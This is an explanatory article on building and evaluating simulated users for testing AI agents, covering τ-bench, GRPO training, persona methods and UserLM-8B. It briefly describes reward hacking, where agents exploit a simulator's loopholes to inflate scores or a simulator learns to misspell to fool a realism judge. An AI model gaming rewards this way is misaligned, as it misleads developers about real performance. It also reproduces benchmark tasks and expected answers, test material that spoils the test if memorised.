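# Training simulated users for agent evaluation and measuring their fidelity to humans

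## What a simulated user does in an agent test

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model that writes the human's side of a conversation with an AI system. The system is usually an agent, meaning a model that can talk and also call software tools, such as a search of an order database or a function that books a flight. A system that only chats is usually called an assistant. Developers use simulated users because what a user says next depends on what the agent has just said, so a fixed list of questions is a poor test of an agent that has to ask for details, get permission and accept corrections.

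*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) describes the drawbacks of testing with real people. Controlled studies are expensive and can't be repeated exactly, because even the same participant behaves differently the second time. Live trials on a product's customers reach far more people, but they can't test a design that exists only in the laboratory, and a bad version leaves customers with a bad impression. Simulated users are cheap, and developers can test any number of systems with the same ones.

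Balog and Zhai define user simulation generally as building a program that, given a task T, a system S and information U about a user, can produce every action this user might take while attempting T with S. At each step, the program chooses the next action based on the current state, which consists of T, S, U and the history H of the interaction so far. In a text conversation, the action is a message. Fidelity is how closely such a program matches real people in wording, behaviour, choices or effect on an agent's results, and the definition does not guarantee it.

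Simulated users can help train agents as well as test them. The agent holds many practice conversations, and a learning algorithm reinforces the behaviour that led to good outcomes. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies this method to agents that use tools. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict how an agent's surroundings will respond, and it treats a user's reply as one such response, alongside a webpage or terminal output. A simulator can also stand in for one particular person when developers want a system to adapt to that person's preferences. U then describes that individual, whereas a test of a customer-service agent needs only a plausible customer.

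### One conversation in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test that many later studies reuse. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The simulated user receives a paragraph describing who the customer is and what they want. This paragraph is the task intent, and the agent never sees it.

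In one airline task, the simulated user plays Mia Li, who wants to switch her most recent reservation from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the same day. If a change is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The instruction also describes her as concise. The agent's policy forbids changing basic economy tickets or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. The task is set at 3 p.m. on May 15.

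The simulated user begins by asking only to change a flight. The agent calls a tool to look up the reservation, which shows that Mia Li bought a basic economy ticket at 6 p.m. the day before. The agent can't change a basic economy ticket, but it can still cancel this one because only 21 hours have passed since the purchase. It explains this and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new flight. The simulated user replies that in that case the agent should just cancel, and the agent calls the cancellation tool, which alters the database.

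The simulator, a 2023 version of GPT-4, samples each message based on the instruction and the conversation so far. It has no access to the agent's tool calls or their results. The conversation ends when the simulator outputs a fixed stop signal, and the agent may take at most 30 actions.

A program then scores the episode without regard to how either side phrased anything. The reward is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

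reward = (final database matches the goal) × (agent's messages contain the required facts)

One task from the shop uses both checks. Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know how much each would save. To earn the reward, the agent must make exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle with the refund to her credit card, and must include both 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. An agent that files the correct return but never mentions 41.64 scores 1 × 0 = 0.

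Such a check works only if the hidden instruction leads to a single correct outcome. If the instruction left out the payment method, the simulated user might name a different card on each run, and an agent that made no mistakes would fail. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions after trial runs, with more than 40 runs for each shop task. They also concede that a reward of 1 does not prove good service, since an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm would break the policy and still pass. Some errors remained after the rewriting. According to the software vendor Future AGI, the 2026 successor to the benchmark includes more than 75 task fixes, some of which removed incorrect expected actions, so some of the failures that the original version attributed to agents were caused by errors in the tasks.

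Because both models sample their messages, the same task unfolds differently each time. Yao and colleagues use this variation to measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded runs, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent with 6 successes in 8 runs has a pass^1 of 0.75, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was below 25%.

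Later benchmarks keep this loop and change the setting. *T1-Bench* (2026) runs it on tasks that span several service domains. *MUA-RL* describes τ²-bench as adding a telecom domain in which the user can also call tools, much as a customer on the phone to technical support has to press the buttons.

### How the simulated user affects the score

The rules, the tools and the answer key stay the same from run to run, and the agent learns the customer's wishes only through the simulated user's messages. Mia Li's instruction contains a fallback in case the change she requests is impossible. If the simulator states both the request and the fallback in its first message, the agent no longer needs to ask what she wants instead. Researchers call this habit of giving most of the task's information at the start "front-loading". A simulator that writes only "change flight" and waits leaves the agent to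 ask for the rest.

The order of requests can matter as much as their content because some tool calls are final. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If the simulated Mei Davis brought up the pet bed and the chair first and the bottle three turns later, the agent might already have filed the exchange, ruling out the return in the answer key. This is presumably why the simulator's instruction is to mention both things together.

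The simulated user also affects whether the agent recovers from a mistake. If the agent proposes the wrong flight, a user who objects gives it a chance to correct the error before anything reaches the database, while one who agrees lets the error through. A simulator that emits the stop signal too early leaves the task unfinished. These outcomes all affect the agent's score, even when the simulator is partly responsible for them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, argue that prompted language models make undemanding customers, which would fit their finding that an agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

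### Writing turns and rating the agent

Zhou and colleagues point out that simulators in agent benchmarks have a second role besides writing messages, which is to rate the agent. τ-bench uses a program for the rating, while other benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to score an output or pick the better of two. The same model can play the customer and then fill in a satisfaction survey.

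A judge can assess qualities that a database check cannot, such as whether the agent asked too many questions or whether the customer would use it again. It can also distinguish a correct refusal from a completed task, which a single 0 or 1 cannot. However, the judge's biases and errors affect the score. The two roles also need to be checked separately against people, because a model that writes convincing complaints may still give ratings that no real customer would.

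### From statistical models to prompted ones

Simulated users are older than large language models. In the 2000s, researchers who built telephone booking systems wanted those systems to learn by trial and error, but had far too few recorded conversations for that. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, mention one system with around 10^87 possible dialogue states, at a time when a typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues. Researchers therefore fitted a statistical model of the user to the recordings and let the system practise against it. Most of these models produced intentions, such as "provide the destination", without the wording. The earliest, from 1997, chose the user's next action from the system's last action alone, so it could give New York as both its departure city and its destination. Later designs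 gave the user a goal. One mapped out every path a conversation could take, choosing at random at some forks and according to the goal at others. Another made the probability of each reply depend on the goal and on a record of what the user had already said.

Rules were a more dependable way to keep simulated users consistent. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, built a simulated customer for cinema tickets, with a goal made up of constraints (the film, the date, the number of people) and questions to ask. A stack of pending actions, called an agenda, kept the customer working towards its goal, and a dialogue succeeded only if the agent answered every question and booked the right tickets within the turn limit. Each new domain took considerable labour because it needed new rules and new annotated dialogues. Prompted language models removed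 most of that labour. Yao and colleagues needed only a paragraph of English per customer, and a general chat model that follows such instructions without further training is now called a prompted simulator. It writes far more varied messages than a template can, but it has no agenda to keep it to its goal. Balog and Zhai add that simulators which generate text directly are harder to interpret, so a researcher cannot easily see why the simulated user behaved as it did or adjust its behaviour.

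### Training by example and by reward

If prompting does not produce a lifelike customer, a developer can train the model further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a real conversation up to some point and adjusts its parameters to make the message the person actually wrote next more probable. This requires a good supply of human text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own messages, and training makes behaviour more likely when it receives a high numerical score, called the reward. The developer therefore needs a good way to score each message or conversation.

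Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same input. In an invented example, an agent has asked for an order number, and the simulator in training samples four replies. A judge scores each reply for realism from 0 to 1.

| Sampled reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where do i find that" | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
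| "W2890441 i think" | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| "My order number is W2890441." | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| "Certainly! My order number is W2890441. Thank you so much!" | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the last column, the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

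The update then raises the probability of the words in the first two replies and lowers that of the words in the last two, in proportion to the advantage. To keep any single step small, GRPO tracks the ratio ρᵢ between a reply's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that sampled it, and maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

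where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated limits. With ε at 0.2, the first reply stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and the last stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. (Implementations apply the ratio word by word, and many add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.) Only differences within the group count. Four equally good replies teach the model nothing, and the best of four bad replies still gets a push upward.

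Training a simulated user with rewards requires a way to score how realistic its messages are. A program can't look up whether a message sounds like a real customer the way it can check a flight booking. One option is an LLM judge, which relies on written instructions and its general training. Another is a discriminator, a classifier that learns from labelled examples of real and simulated users' text to estimate the probability that a message is real. Either can make errors that a model will learn to exploit during training.

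Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In 2016, Li and colleagues warned, without using the term, that an agent could learn to exploit the errors and loopholes of a simulated user built from data, making failed dialogues look successful and inflating its score. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) reports a related problem, that agents fitted too closely to one simulator often do badly with another simulator or with people. Reward hacking can also occur when the simulator is the model being trained. For example, if a judge took typing errors as a sign of a human author, training with GRPO would teach the simulator to misspell.

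## Prompting a general model to play the user

A prompted simulator is the cheapest kind of simulated user. It needs no human conversations, and a developer can change the customer by editing a sentence. A short prompt for testing a shop's support agent might read:

> You are a customer typing into a shop's support chat. The agent you are talking to works for the shop, and you must never do their job for them. Your new kettle leaks and you want a replacement. If the shop has none left, you will take a refund to the card you paid with. You know your surname (Okafor) and your order number (48213). If you are asked for anything else, say you don't have it. Start with only the problem, then give details when the agent asks for them, one or two per message. Write short messages, the way people type on a phone. Once the agent has confirmed a replacement or a refund, or has refused both, reply with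 DONE and nothing else.

The prompt's opening line tells the model to play the user, because a chat model can slip back into answering requests instead of making them. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024), a test of agents that use tools, shows a simulated user that turned into an assistant partway through. The simulator did better when the agent was described to it as another user, "User B".

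The task intent comes next, with a fallback so that the conversation has only one correct ending. The line about the surname and order number sets what Lu and colleagues call a knowledge boundary. Without one, the model tends to make things up. In one of their examples, the simulated user only had to ask the agent to postpone a reminder, but when the agent asked for the reminder's content, the simulator invented it.

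The rule about details is meant to stop the simulated user from revealing everything at the start. The simulator in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) is similarly told to disclose information gradually and wait for the agent to ask. *TEA-Bench* (2026), which tests emotional-support agents, uses a separate prompt for the opening message so that the user starts tentatively and holds back most of the story. A widely used prompt, reprinted in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), also gives the user a motive for withholding details. The user wants to minimise effort, and so makes vague requests and lets the AI ask questions. The prompt also has the model write private notes before each message on whether the AI has solved the problem. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) uses a separate model call for such notes, updating a record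 of the user's state after every exchange.

The line about phone typing sets the style, and the last line supplies the stopping signal, which often causes problems. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, describes editing the τ²-bench user prompt because simulated users were ending conversations too early. The edited prompt forbids the user to output the signal for a transfer to a human until the agent has announced the transfer. Edits like this change the test, so two agents' scores are comparable only if both faced the same user prompt.

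Simulated users make many errors even when carefully prompted. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) reports an error rate of 40% in the shop domain, with a critical error rate of 12%. In the telecom domain, the rates were 16% and 6%. The simulated user there has a mock phone and checks whether airplane mode is on instead of making up an answer.

Suh and colleagues also tried taking the first message from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models, and having the simulator write the rest of the user's messages. They also tried adding a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. Training with either change produced better assistants, but neither worked as well as a simulator fine-tuned on human messages.

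### Why a helpful model makes an unusual user

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train chat models to be helpful and explicit, whereas real users may be ambiguous, impatient or uncooperative. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes how people put as little effort as they can into each turn and refine their request as they go. It also found that better assistants made worse simulated users. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people and likewise found that more capable models were not more faithful.

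*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers on τ²-bench tasks. The default simulator averaged 54.6 words per message, while people averaged 9.2. Its opening messages were also longer, at 72 words compared with about 20 for people. The simulator was both more polite and more emotional than real customers, using polite phrases more than three times as often and emotional language about twelve times as often.

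A simulated user that states its requests explicitly can skip whole stretches of a conversation. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a person setting up a voice assistant asked for a female voice, accepted a Colombian one, had problems with it, and only then asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated user asked for the Mexican voice straight away, so the agent never had to deal with a customer who had changed their mind.

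All this tends to make the agent's job easier, and the gap between simulated and human users on τ-bench can be wider than Zhou and colleagues found. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent's success rate was 19 to 21 points higher with three frontier models playing the customer than with people. With two small Qwen models, it was about 15 points lower than with people, so a developer cannot correct the simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

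### Four kinds of difficult customer

An obvious remedy is to make the simulated user harder to deal with. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) chose four behaviours based on marketing research and logs of real conversations. Some users ask for things the agent's tools can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. Some drift into small talk and complain if the agent ignores it. Some lose their temper over delays and refusals. Others send fragments such as "Book train, 2", or press send in the middle of a word.

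Shim and colleagues built extra modules around a prompted GPT-4.1-mini to simulate users who make impossible requests, make small talk, get angry or send fragments. One module splits the task intent into pieces and tracks which ones the user has conveyed. If the simulator tries to leave early, this module makes sure it conveys the rest. Another module blocks the stopping signal while the agent still needs a confirmation. A model adds three impossible requests to the intent. For small talk, a model writes a remark in the voice of a random persona and merges it into the ordinary message. The user is more likely to get angry after each failure or delay, and once angry, stays cynical to the end. To produce fragments, the system either shortens the message in the style of real terse users or cuts it off at a random point. After a cut-off, the tracker marks the lost information as unsent.

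They tested five agents on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. These are the success rates, in percent, for two of the agents:

| Agent and test | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Small talk | Impatience | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
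| Qwen3-235B, MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, τ-bench | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |

Small talk lowered success the most, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative users. The agent apologized repeatedly to impatient users, which used up some of its 30 allowed steps.

The modules reduced task completion much more than describing the same behaviour in the prompt did. GPT-4.1-mini completed 93.5% of MultiWOZ tasks with a cooperative user, 92.4% when the prompt described a user who was both impatient and fragmentary, and 80.1% when the modules produced that behaviour. Nine annotators judged the modular version more realistic in about 70% of comparisons.

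However, the annotators were comparing two simulators with each other, so their preference doesn't show that either resembles a person. The design also doesn't establish how often real customers digress or lose their temper, and the success rate across all customers depends on how common these behaviors are. Shim and colleagues also reran every conversation in which the user had failed to convey the full intent. This is fair to the agent, but it excludes customers who never mention a detail the agent needs.

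### Searching for better instructions

Chopra and colleagues replaced the researcher's choice of behaviours with an automatic search, which they call Persona Policies. The search improves a short Python program that writes a set of personas for a given task. Each persona is a passage of roughly 150 to 250 words that the developer appends to the simulator's usual prompt. The persona changes how the customer communicates but not what the customer wants.

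To score a version of the program, they run conversations with its personas and reduce each one to 19 numbers, such as words per message, how much identifying information comes in the first message, and how often the user pushes back. A classifier trained on real customers and the default simulator then estimates the probability P that the user is human. A second score, B, measures how well the group of personas covers the range of real customers (this is behavioural coverage, not the share of an intent that the user has conveyed):

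B = max(0, 1 − min(1, err / 2d))

Here err is the average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, plus the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and d is the average distance between two real conversations. For example, if the two averages are 2 and 1 and d is 3, then B is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Ten copies of one realistic conversation with a complaining customer would score badly, because most real conversations would be far from it.

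The search maximises λP + (1 − λ)B, gradually giving B more weight. In each of up to 70 rounds, a language model reads a critique of the best and worst conversations and edits the program. The starting version used labels such as "terse" and "skeptical". The evolved versions gave more practical instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message or answering only one of the agent's questions at a time.

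On the shop tasks, with a Qwen3 model as the simulator, P rose from 0.11 for the default user to 0.36 for the starting program and 0.78 for the evolved one. Real customers scored 0.95. B rose from 0.05 to 0.60, about the same as for small groups of real customers. A search that started from only polite, patient traits did equally well, which suggests that the difficult behaviour came from the human data rather than the starting labels.

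The classifier behind these scores learned to separate people from one particular simulator, so a high P may only mean that the new user is unlike the old one. In a blind test that partly addresses this problem, sixteen annotators judged the evolved users human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator. In a live study, an agent trained partly on the evolved users completed 36.4% of tasks with people, compared with 29.5% for one trained on default users, though a gap that size could easily be chance in 239 chats. The method is also harder to set up than ordinary prompting because it needs real conversations from the same domain, 222 of them for the shop.

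### Borrowing the habits of real users

For *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) based each persona on a real person by having GPT-4o read the WildChat conversations of 7,311 people and write a style manual for each, which yielded 7,275 usable profiles. A manual contains up to 15 commands, each with examples from the person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" to show hesitation, with "hmm i think the older people" as an example. The examples show how far to take each habit. The prompt gives the manual top priority for writing style, while the task instructions still determine what the user wants.

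To measure fidelity, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 real conversations with and without profiles, after removing any examples that came from the conversation under test. An LLM judge decided whether each simulation matched the original on five dimensions. Profiles raised the overall match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. The rate for technical knowledge was about 93% with or without profiles, while the average for the other four dimensions, which concern manner, rose from about 7% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both sides of the conversation and judged the result, so the scores may be biased towards the traits that GPT-4o treats as distinctive in a person's style.

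Zhu and colleagues gave random profiles to six simulator models on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Average success fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on retail tasks. They describe the drop as realistic friction, but randomly reassigning the profiles moved each model's result by more than that, an average of 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 points on retail tasks.

Some of the failures were also the simulator's fault. In one task the customer had to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulator with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel at the first offer. That failure is not evidence about the agent, because the simulator did not follow its instructions. In another task, a terse simulated user told the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed" without naming the two it meant, and the agent cancelled four, though a real customer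 might well be that vague.

### Directive amplification

The original τ-bench tasks mix facts with instructions about behaviour, such as "You are extremely distraught". Zhu and colleagues found that models exaggerate such instructions, each in its own way, and named the effect Directive Amplification. Given that instruction, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears. GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." To measure the effect, they had a model strip out the behavioural instructions and keep the facts:

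| Simulator | Measure | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Acted-out gestures | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Acted-out gestures | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Frustration words | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Characters per message | 1,218 | 514 |
| GPT-4o | Frustration words | 1.2% | 0.9% |

A developer who writes "be angry" in the prompt therefore gets a different customer from each model. This may also explain why the default simulator in Chopra and colleagues' comparison used much more emotional language than people did.

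Removing the instructions raised the agent's success in the shop with all six simulators, from an average of 61.4% to 68.4%. The theatrics can't fully explain this, because the biggest gain, 16.7 points, came with GPT-4o, whose wording had hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hostile instructions make long, multi-step tasks harder, and some of those instructions may have been part of what the tasks tested.

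### When prompting is good enough

A persona can make a simulated user seem more human without making the test more accurate. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), which proposes a rival method, compared Persona Policies and RealUserSim with 483 human conversations on τ²-bench, in which people succeeded 61% of the time. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator and no persona, the agent's success rate differed from the human figure by 21 points. The gap was 34 points with Persona Policies and 32 with RealUserSim, although a judge found both harder to tell from people. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the gap was 9 points without a persona, 22 with Persona Policies and 11 with RealUserSim, and only RealUserSim with randomly drawn profiles came closer than the plain prompt, with a gap of 5 points.

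A plain prompt is usually enough for early debugging. It will expose an agent that calls the wrong tool, repeats itself or forgets to ask for confirmation. An agent that fails with a clear and patient simulated customer will probably fail with real ones too, but success with that customer is much weaker evidence of how the agent will do with real ones. Because simulators make errors too, a developer should read the failed conversations before blaming the agent.

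Prompting also suits complicated intents. Suh and colleagues note that their fine-tuned simulator struggles with task instructions thousands of tokens long because it learned from one-line summaries of what a user wanted. Naous and colleagues, however, found that trained user models kept to their role and intent better than prompted ones. The findings may differ because the instructions differed in length.

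A prompted user is a poor basis for predicting how many real customers an agent will satisfy. In Zhu and colleagues' shop tasks without the behavioural instructions, the same agent had a success rate of 50.9% when GPT-5-mini played the customer and 77.2% when GPT-4o did.

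## Fine-tuning on what real users wrote and thought

Chat logs can supply human messages for supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft trained its 2025 model UserLM-8B on such logs, and *Flipping the Dialogue* describes how the model was built. Later studies compare their own simulators with UserLM-8B.

### From chat logs to training examples

The developers started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat. Many were near-copies made from prompt templates with small changes to the input. One template accounted for as many as 81,196 conversations, and a model trained on them would learn to produce the template. The developers found such templates by counting seven-word sequences in the opening messages, and removed them, which left 384,336 conversations. They then split the data by user so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and test data. Otherwise the model could have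 scored well by learning the habits of the people in the test.

Each conversation also needed an intent, so that developers testing an assistant on a particular task could tell the simulator what to ask for. GPT-4o wrote each intent as a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted over the whole conversation. If an intent contains everything the user said, the simulator just copies it, so the intents included only the overall goal.

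One of the examples in GPT-4o's instructions is a conversation in which the user wants to know about ways to lose weight and whether certain drugs cause weight gain. The user sends three messages, which would make four training examples:

| What the model is given | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| The intent | "does allertine cause weight gain" |
| The intent and the conversation up to the first reply | "do antihistamines cause weight gain" |
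| The intent and the conversation up to the second reply | "how much weight can i lose by cutting sugar for 40 days" |
| The intent and the whole conversation | A marker that ends the conversation |

The model uses the assistant's replies as context but does not learn to write them. The 343,951 training conversations produced about 1.05 million examples, roughly three each, so the average conversation had only two user messages.

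Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the loss

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log P_θ(uₜ₊₁ | I, cₜ) ]

where I is the intent, cₜ is the conversation up to the assistant's reply number t, uₜ₊₁ is the user's next message or the end marker, and E is the average over conversations. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a message has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the message has a probability of 1/64 and adds ln 64, or about 4.16, to the loss.

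Dividing that figure by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, which is 4 in this example. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On the WildChat test conversations, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 4.33, compared with 21.40 for a prompted Llama 3 chat model of the same size. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, the figures were 7.42 and 36.29.

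The intents make these numbers look somewhat better than they should. In the weight example, the user doesn't bring up dieting until the third message, but the intent mentions it from the start because GPT-4o wrote it after reading the whole conversation. Without intents, UserLM-8B's perplexity on PRISM rises to 14.92, still far below the chat model's 40.25, so most of the advantage comes from the training.

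### What UserLM-8B learned

The developers compared UserLM-8B with GPT-4o, which they had prompted to spread information over several messages and make the occasional typing error.

| Measure (%) | UserLM-8B | GPT-4o | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.6 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 80.2 | 3.3 | 90.2 |
| Agreement with real users on when to stop (F1) | 63.5 | 1.4 | – |
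| Stays in the user's role | 94.0 | 38.9 | – |
| Sticks to its original question | 94.7 | 71.0 | – |

F1 combines precision (the share of the simulator's endings that were real) with recall (the share of real endings it found). GPT-4o scored so low because it almost never ended a conversation. To test whether a simulator stays in its role, the developers had it ask a multiple-choice question, then had the assistant ask it for the answer. A simulator that gave an answer had taken on the assistant's role. To test whether a simulator sticks to its question, they had the assistant suggest a different topic.

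An earlier simulator, which *Flipping the Dialogue* includes as a baseline, did even better on both of those tests. Wang, Li and colleagues describe it in *Know You First and Be You Better*, and it is built around users' implicit profiles. It stayed in its role 98.1% of the time and stuck to its question 97.6% of the time, although its F1 for endings was only 21.3. Training on human messages therefore seems to help simulators in general keep to the user's side of the conversation.

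UserLM-8B began as a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. When the developers started from the chat version instead, the AI detector's score dropped from 80.2 to 56.5 and the F1 for endings from 63.5 to 57.0. They suggest that chat models learn largely from synthetic text unlike what users write. The simulator built from the chat version stuck to its question slightly more often, at 97.8%.

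### How it drifts from the task

A simulator that stays on topic can still misstate its goal. In a second experiment, UserLM-8B and GPT-4o each played a user who needed help with one of 65 maths or programming tasks. GPT-4o was the assistant in both cases. It solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The developers conclude that realistic users are harder to help.

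Part of the drop may also be due to UserLM-8B leaving out information that the assistant needed. The success rate fell from 85% to 46% on maths problems, but only from 70% to 63% on programming tasks. Every detail in the maths problems was necessary, and UserLM-8B conveyed 76.5% of them, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. An assistant can't solve a word problem if the user leaves out one of the numbers, so Shim and colleagues reran conversations with missing information. Here, such conversations count as failures by the assistant.

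In 43.8% of conversations, UserLM-8B also added at least one requirement that was not in the task, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. These were mostly sample test cases, function names, and restrictions such as not using Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. Real users also add requirements as they go, but an invented one can make an automatic check unreliable. If the simulated user insists on calling the function "rabbit", an assistant that complies may fail a test that expects another name.

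The developers needed four filters to get usable conversations from the model in this experiment. They stopped it from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here", blocked the end marker, and discarded any message that repeated an earlier one or the intent word for word. They also discarded messages of fewer than three words or more than 25, because longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem. The length limit is therefore partly responsible for how gradually UserLM-8B revealed the task. Microsoft's *UserLM-8b model card* recommends the same filters and warns that the model will probably need adapting to new tasks.

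### Choosing the next move

An intent for the whole conversation doesn't determine what the user does next. After a faulty answer, one person might report the error, another might rephrase the request, and a third might give up and ask about something else. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) separates the choice of move from the wording:

π(u | c, p) = Σ_z P(z | c, p) π(u | c, p, z)

Here u is the next message, c the conversation so far, p any information about the user, and z a label for the move, such as "report an error". Ordinary fine-tuning learns only the left-hand side, where all the moves are mixed together, so a developer can't request a particular move. A simulator that takes z as an input makes this possible. During reinforcement learning, a separate model with fixed parameters labels the finished message to check whether the simulator made the requested move. The label controls only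 the type of message, so a simulator asked to report an error could do so but still invent the details.

### What the logs leave out

People often don't tell an assistant what they think of its answers. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help preparing for a trip. The person is anxious about travelling abroad with little experience, but their message reads like any other travel question. The assistant replies with a standard checklist. The person finds it generic and notices that it ignores the conference they are going to, but their next message just asks for a structured breakdown.

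A model trained on this log can learn that users often ask for a breakdown after getting a checklist, but not that this person was disappointed. A different answer might not have disappointed them, and a simulator that doesn't represent disappointment has less information for predicting what they would have said instead. It also can't report whether the simulated user was satisfied, so a developer who wants a rating has to get it from a separate judge.

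### Thoughts that a model wrote afterwards

In October 2026, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, presented simulators that evaluate the assistant's last reply before writing each message. The evaluation has five parts:

- a thought in the first person
- a rating from 1 to 5
- whether the assistant followed the instructions (yes, no or partially)
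- a reaction (critique, praise or neutral)
- a summary of any critique or praise in two to five words

If z is the evaluation, u the message and c the conversation so far, the simulator learns

P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) × P(u | z, c)

It first produces an evaluation and then a message that fits it.

WildChat contains no such evaluations, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write them. They cleaned the collection more strictly than UserLM-8B's developers had, which left 135,901 conversations. For every user message after the first, Gemini read the conversation, including that message, and inferred what the user was thinking just before typing it. Of the resulting 238,636 evaluations, 14.15% contained a critique, 1.26% contained praise, and the rest were neutral.

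Naous and colleagues then fine-tuned base versions of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, with and without the evaluations. They tested them at 9,484 points in conversations they had held back, including 3,464 where the real user had criticised the assistant. An F1 score measured whether the simulators criticised it at the same points. To measure realism, the researchers used perplexity and a score based on ten statistics of the text, such as words per message, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation:

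score = 1 − (1/10) Σₘ | simulatorₘ / humanₘ − 1 |

If people average 20 words per message and the simulator averages 25, its error on that statistic is 0.25. A simulator that matches people on all ten statistics scores 1.

| Gemma 3 model | Trained on | Critique F1 | Text statistics | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Messages only | 72.1 | 0.750 | 4.05 |
| 4B | Evaluations and messages | 69.3 | 0.763 | 3.65 |
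| 12B | Messages only | 74.4 | 0.773 | 3.33 |
| 12B | Evaluations and messages | 73.0 | 0.864 | 3.13 |
| 27B | Messages only | 73.8 | 0.859 | 3.30 |
| 27B | Evaluations and messages | 69.9 | 0.848 | 3.11 |

The evaluations lowered perplexity at every model size and improved the text statistics for the two smaller models. However, they reduced agreement on when to criticise by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and by 4.9 to 6.5 points in a repeat of the experiment with Qwen 2.5 models. On this measure, the largest Gemma simulator did slightly worse than a prompted model of the same size, which scored 72.4.

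The 27B simulator with evaluations criticised the assistant too rarely. It did so at only 56% of the points where real users did, compared with 61% for the version without evaluations, although when it did criticise, the real user had nearly always done so too. Naous and colleagues suggest that thinking first makes a simulator more cautious. An experiment with the 12B model supports this. When its evaluation consisted only of a rating, its F1 rose to 76.4, above the version trained only on messages. Adding the other parts of the evaluation improved the text statistics but lowered the F1.

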